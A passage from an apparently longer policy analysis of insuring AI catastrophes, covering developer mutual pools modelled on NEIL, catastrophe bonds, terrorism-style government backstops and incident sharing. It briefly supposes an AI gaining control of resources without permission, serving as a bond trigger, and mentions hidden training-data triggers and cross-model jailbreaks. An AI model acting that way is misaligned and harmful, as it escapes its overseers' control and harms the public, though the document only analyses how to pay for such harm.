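If members fail independently, the second $30 billion removes almost all the unpaid loss, because three separate catastrophes in one year are extremely unlikely. At β = 10 percent, the second $30 billion reduces the unpaid loss by more, $66 million a year compared with $44 million, but leaves $120 million a year unpaid. Only shared catastrophes can realistically exhaust the larger pool, and each further $30 billion reduces the unpaid loss by just $30 million a year. To remove it entirely, each company would have to be able to pay for its own catastrophe in full, and then the pool would have no purpose.

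Members' promises are also least reliable after a shared catastrophe. If the disaster halved what each company could pay, a $10 billion promise would yield $5 billion, and the unpaid loss from that event would return to $150 billion. NEIL requires its members to keep an investment-grade credit rating or post security for the extra premiums it can demand after bad years. It has never demanded them since it began in 1973, so the arrangement is untested. A credit rating measures a company's financial strength before the accident, and agencies would probably downgrade several developers at once after a shared one. Security posted in advance, such as a bank letter of credit, is therefore worth more to a pool of AI developers than to NEIL.

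Money from outside the pool does not depend on the members' survival. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers and reinsurers but not exceed their capacity. It recommends that a developers' mutual work with traditional insurers but does not expect them to supply most of the money. If reinsurers added $20 billion to the six-company pool, a shared catastrophe would still leave $130 billion unpaid.

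### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes one for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the entity would use some or all of the money for compensation, and the investors would lose that amount.

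Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over the money at the start, so it is available even if every developer fails on the same day. This security is expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, partly because they tie up the full amount, while a reinsurer can back many policies with the same capital.

AI Frontiers guesses that the bond's expected loss would be 2 percent of the principal a year. Investors would also want a premium of four to six times that amount because the risk is new and hard to model, so the coupon would be 10 to 14 percent. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators made the bonds compulsory or investors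 became more confident. At $5 billion, the bonds would cover about 3 percent of the $150 billion that a shared catastrophe leaves unpaid in the six-company example.

The bond could do more for victims if it paid only when the pool ran short. At β = 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the six companies causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 5.4 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.22 percent. By AI Frontiers' formula, a bond that paid on the first catastrophe would cost 27 to 38 percent of its cover a year, and victims would gain nothing, because the pool can already pay for one catastrophe. A bond that paid only when two or more companies caused catastrophes in the same year would cost 1.1 to 1.5 percent, or $55 million to $76 million a year for $5 billion of cover. Victims would receive about $11 million a year on average. Investors would probably ask for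 a much higher price, since nobody can show them that the chance is 0.22 percent rather than 2 percent.

Any such bond needs a precise trigger. AI Frontiers discusses three:

- **Court-awarded damages.** This is the most accurate trigger but a slow one, and victims and investors might wait years for a final judgment.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. Payment could be fast, but it is hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
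- **Total losses across the industry.** The bond would pay once losses attributed to AI passed a set level, whichever company had caused them.

A trigger based on total losses best suits a pool worried about shared failure. If the pool set the trigger at $30 billion, the bond would start to pay when the pool's own money ran out, and nobody would need to prove that several disasters had the same cause. AI Frontiers objects that this trigger weakens each developer's incentive to be careful, because all the developers share the cost. It suggests offsetting this by tying each developer's coupon to an independent safety score. It also suggests combining triggers, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it.

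Investors normally like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes do not depend on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably send AI companies' shares down. AI Frontiers argues that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would make the bonds easier to sell to hedge funds, but somebody would have to take the other side of the bet, so the loss would still fall on the financial system at a bad time. AI Frontiers also argues that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest the risk was higher than developers assumed, but it could equally mean that investors could not judge the risk at all.

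### Government backstops for terrorism

A backstop is a promise, usually from a government, to pay losses above what private layers can cover. Britain and the United States each created one after terrorism drove insurers out of the market.

Britain's Pool Re dates from 1993. Bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army had led commercial reinsurers to withdraw, and property in London was becoming uninsurable. Insurers pass their terrorism risk to Pool Re, and the government backs its reserves. The cover was designed for bombings, but according to CSIS, Pool Re extended it in 2018 to physical damage from cyberterrorism.

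Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the American programme, which was created by the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible set as a percentage of its premiums. If the damage passes a threshold, the government pays most of the rest. The Treasury must later recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance, but only if total insured losses stay below levels set by law. Taxpayers could therefore permanently bear much of the cost of the largest attacks.

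As part of the programme, the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack in detail once a year, and insurers calculate what they and the government would owe. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants that released a lot of radiation, exceeded $240 billion. Participation has been compulsory for all but small insurers since 2017, and the programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

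Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. It would suit a developers' pool well, because the scenario could specify a flaw in several companies' models, and insurers could work out which companies would owe money, how much and when. That would give planners a first estimate of the harm from a shared flaw, for which there is no evidence today, but it would do little to show how likely such a loss is. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that AI catastrophes might cascade far beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios.

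### Layered proposals for AI

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposed three layers of coverage for AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme losses. The nuclear second layer, by contrast, exists only for disasters. Frequent small losses are much easier to pool, and the developers could easily have paid for the breaches at Irregular's customers even though four companies were involved. But in the six-company example, Stetler's pool would pay nothing toward a $30 billion catastrophe. The government would take nearly all of the shared risk and the separate risk too.

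*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that private insurers pay first, followed by a mutual of developers and perhaps catastrophe bonds, with a government backstop covering the excess. The companies would therefore keep a large stake in preventing disasters. In return for the backstop, the government would get concessions such as security requirements, transparency rules or contributions from developers. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models' ability to help with weapons or hacking, which no private evaluator could produce.

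CSIS recommends much the same order and wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. It gives figures of about $500 million for private cover and the low tens of billions for an industry pool, which it attributes to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That report calls the proportions of its layers illustrative, and $500 million is also the private cover required for one nuclear site, so the figures are best read as a starting point. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also uses the Price-Anderson Act as its model.

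The main objection is that a backstop subsidizes risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made insurers or their clients less careful. Carpenter and colleagues think the deductibles and surcharges are enough to keep insurers pricing the risk properly. CSIS argues that if a private AI insurance market develops as optimists expect, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

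CSIS's argument is too generous, because a guarantee against a rare event has a cost every year even if the event never comes. In the six-company example, a government that covered everything above the pool's $30 billion would expect to pay $186 million a year at β = 10 percent, and could charge each company $31 million a year. The fair charge would be about $7 million if β were zero and $127 million if it were 50 percent. Since nobody knows β, the government would have to guess at a price, and developers would argue for the low end.

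The best reply to the subsidy objection is that developers already have a free, unwritten guarantee, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a huge disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that an explicit promise lets the government attach conditions and charge for it. The report adds that the Price-Anderson Act has earned the government a modest net income. That income is only weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no American accident has ever reached the industry's own second layer of coverage.

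A backstop encourages recklessness less if it relieves only the victims and not the companies. In the six-company example, a company that causes a catastrophe loses $5 billion, and so does every other member. Those losses stay the same if the backstop pays only victims, and only after the companies have paid everything they promised. It would weaken incentives more if Congress reduced the companies' promised payments in exchange, or if the backstop paid before the pool was empty.

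Recovering the money afterwards would be harder than under the terrorism programme, where the Treasury can spread its surcharges across commercial policyholders throughout the country. After a shared catastrophe, six developers would have to repay $150 billion, or $25 billion each. Over 20 years without interest, each would pay $1.25 billion a year, assuming all six survived.

### Deciding that an AI catastrophe has happened

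Before a backstop pays, someone must certify that the disaster qualifies, as the Secretary of the Treasury does under the American terrorism insurance programme. CSIS wants an AI statute to specify which kinds of model failure count, how large the total loss must be, and who decides. It warns that without clear wording, lawsuits over the trigger would take up the backstop's first decade, and it cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya attack.

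The hardest decision is which failures count, because "a failure of a foundation model" could describe a hidden trigger in training data, a theft followed by an attack, or a customer's reckless use of a model that worked as intended. A government backstop for a developers' pool could avoid much of this difficulty by basing its payments on how much the pool has paid. If a statute made developers liable for catastrophes, the government would pay once the pool had spent its limit within twelve months, whatever the causes. A court would still have to find the developers liable, but nobody would have to prove that their failures were connected.

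Certification can also leave gaps between private and public cover. Mukusha's (2021) *Summary of NPPD Nuclear Liability, Property, and Accidental Outage Insurance*, prepared for a Nebraska utility, lists NEIL's terrorism limit as $3.24 billion for non-certified nuclear events and about $1.83 billion for other non-certified events. The financial rules for an attack could therefore depend on a government decision made afterwards, so plant owners cannot know them in advance.

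Proposals also differ on timing. CSIS calls for an incident database first, because a backstop created without loss data would be set "in the dark." *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that waiting would be a mistake, because insurers abandoned terrorism cover so quickly after September 2001. Congress could reconcile the two by passing the rules on certification, liability and charges early and setting the amounts later, since only the amounts depend heavily on loss data.

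### Making shared failures rarer

The measures described so far determine who pays after a shared failure. Lowering β would instead reduce the number of such failures. Halving β from 10 to 5 percent would cut the unpaid loss in the six-company example from $186 million to about $115 million a year, a slightly larger reduction than the companies would achieve by promising another $30 billion.

A pool could require its members to use different suppliers, but the cost would depend heavily on the kind of supplier. Irregular is a small company, so the developers could afford to fund a second testing firm of similar size. They could do little about chips, because building an alternative to TSMC would take many years and far more money. Requiring different training methods would also be expensive, since developers avoid methods that share fewer weaknesses for fear of falling behind. No one has published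 an estimate of what a diversity requirement would cost frontier developers.

Using two testing firms instead of one would reduce the risk that all developers fail together but raise the risk that some do. Suppose again that each firm has an independent 5 percent yearly chance of a serious error. If four developers share one firm, all four are exposed in 5 percent of years. If two developers use each of two firms, all four are exposed in 0.25 percent of years, but at least two are exposed in nearly 10 percent. A pool would usually prefer the second arrangement because it could draw on the unaffected members.

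Different suppliers may still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did when they wrote their programs separately. Requiring companies to use different suppliers could also push a company toward a worse one. The six companies' catastrophes cost society an average of $1.8 billion a year. If the requirement raised each company's annual risk of catastrophe by more than about 4 percent (from 1 percent to 1.04 percent), the extra damage would exceed the $71 million a year saved by halving β.

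The same reasoning can justify a safety technique that every company shares. Suppose a shared technique halves each company's yearly risk to 0.5 percent but raises β from 10 to 20 percent. The chance of a shared catastrophe stays at 0.1 percent a year, separate catastrophes become less than half as common, and the unpaid loss falls from $186 million to about $157 million. A pool should therefore track the chance of a shared catastrophe (β multiplied by each company's risk) and should not reject a good safeguard just because every company would use it. It could reasonably ask members to add a second, different safeguard.

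### Passing on each flaw

A pool could also require any member that finds a dangerous flaw to tell the others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government-run version of this. Developers would send structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialist groups able to respond. Mehta borrows from the banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which were designed to detect risks building up across many banks at once. The scheme covers models that companies use internally, where most of the breaches of 2026 began.

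Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of near-miss reports every year to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. They report because NASA removes identifying details and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. CSIS recommends a similar database for AI, with mandatory reporting of severe incidents. According to CSIS, a July 2026 Illinois law already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

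The aviation model fits a developers' pool less well than it fits the wider economy. A report from one of thousands of pilots stays anonymous, but in a pool of six companies the others would often guess which one had the problem. CSIS thinks AI incidents are safer to publish than software vulnerabilities, because an account of a hallucinated medical code gives attackers nothing useful. That is true of ordinary mistakes, but attackers could use a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The pool would therefore need a private channel for reporting such jailbreaks, and would have to wait until every member had a fix before publishing anything about them.

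The direct cost of sharing incident reports would be small, probably the salaries of a few staff at each company and at the pool. Legal exposure would cost more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that companies often bury what they learn from an incident because it could become evidence of negligence. CSIS proposes protecting submitted reports from disclosure in lawsuits and from public records requests. This would encourage developers to report, but it could make it harder for victims to prove their case, so a court might need access to the reports after a catastrophe.

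A member that ignored a flaw after a warning from the pool would also find it difficult to claim later that it had taken reasonable care. A developers' mutual could add financial pressure by withholding surplus payments from a company that left a known flaw unrepaired, or by requiring proof of the repair before renewing its cover. NEIL returns surplus money to its members in good years, and Constellation expected to receive $114 million for 2025.

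Sharing warnings helps only with flaws that leave time to act. Suppose half of the shared risk in the six-company example comes from flaws that cause trouble at random times, and the other half from attacks that strike every company on the same day. If prompt warnings removed four-fifths of the random half, β would fall from 10 to 6 percent, and the unpaid loss would fall to about $129 million a year. That reduction is nearly as large as the one from doubling the pool, at a small fraction of the cost. The figures are invented, and the benefit would be much smaller if most of the danger came from deliberate attacks.

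### Losses beyond every layer

A large enough catastrophe would exceed what any of these arrangements could pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates the health-related losses of the coronavirus pandemic in the United States at more than $10 trillion, about a third of the country's yearly output and more than 300 times what the six-company pool could pay. A government can borrow or tax to compensate people in one region or industry. But when a disaster harms nearly everyone, few unharmed people are left to tax, and a national backstop has the same problem as a pool whose members have all failed.

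A pool would also leave much of the harm uncompensated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a wider slowdown. A pool pays people who can win a claim against a developer, and most workers who lost their jobs in the slowdown could not win one.

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which no payment could compensate for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts this but suggests that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes might help prevent the largest ones. The law professor Gabriel Weil, one of its many co-authors, would also make developers pay punitive damages when they cause a limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that they pay for the risk they took while they still can. Other scholars would limit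 or ban punitive damages for catastrophic harm because insurers find them hard to cover. Weil's rule would create a new kind of shared loss. If four developers had the same near miss, they could all face large claims in the same year, though they could still pay.
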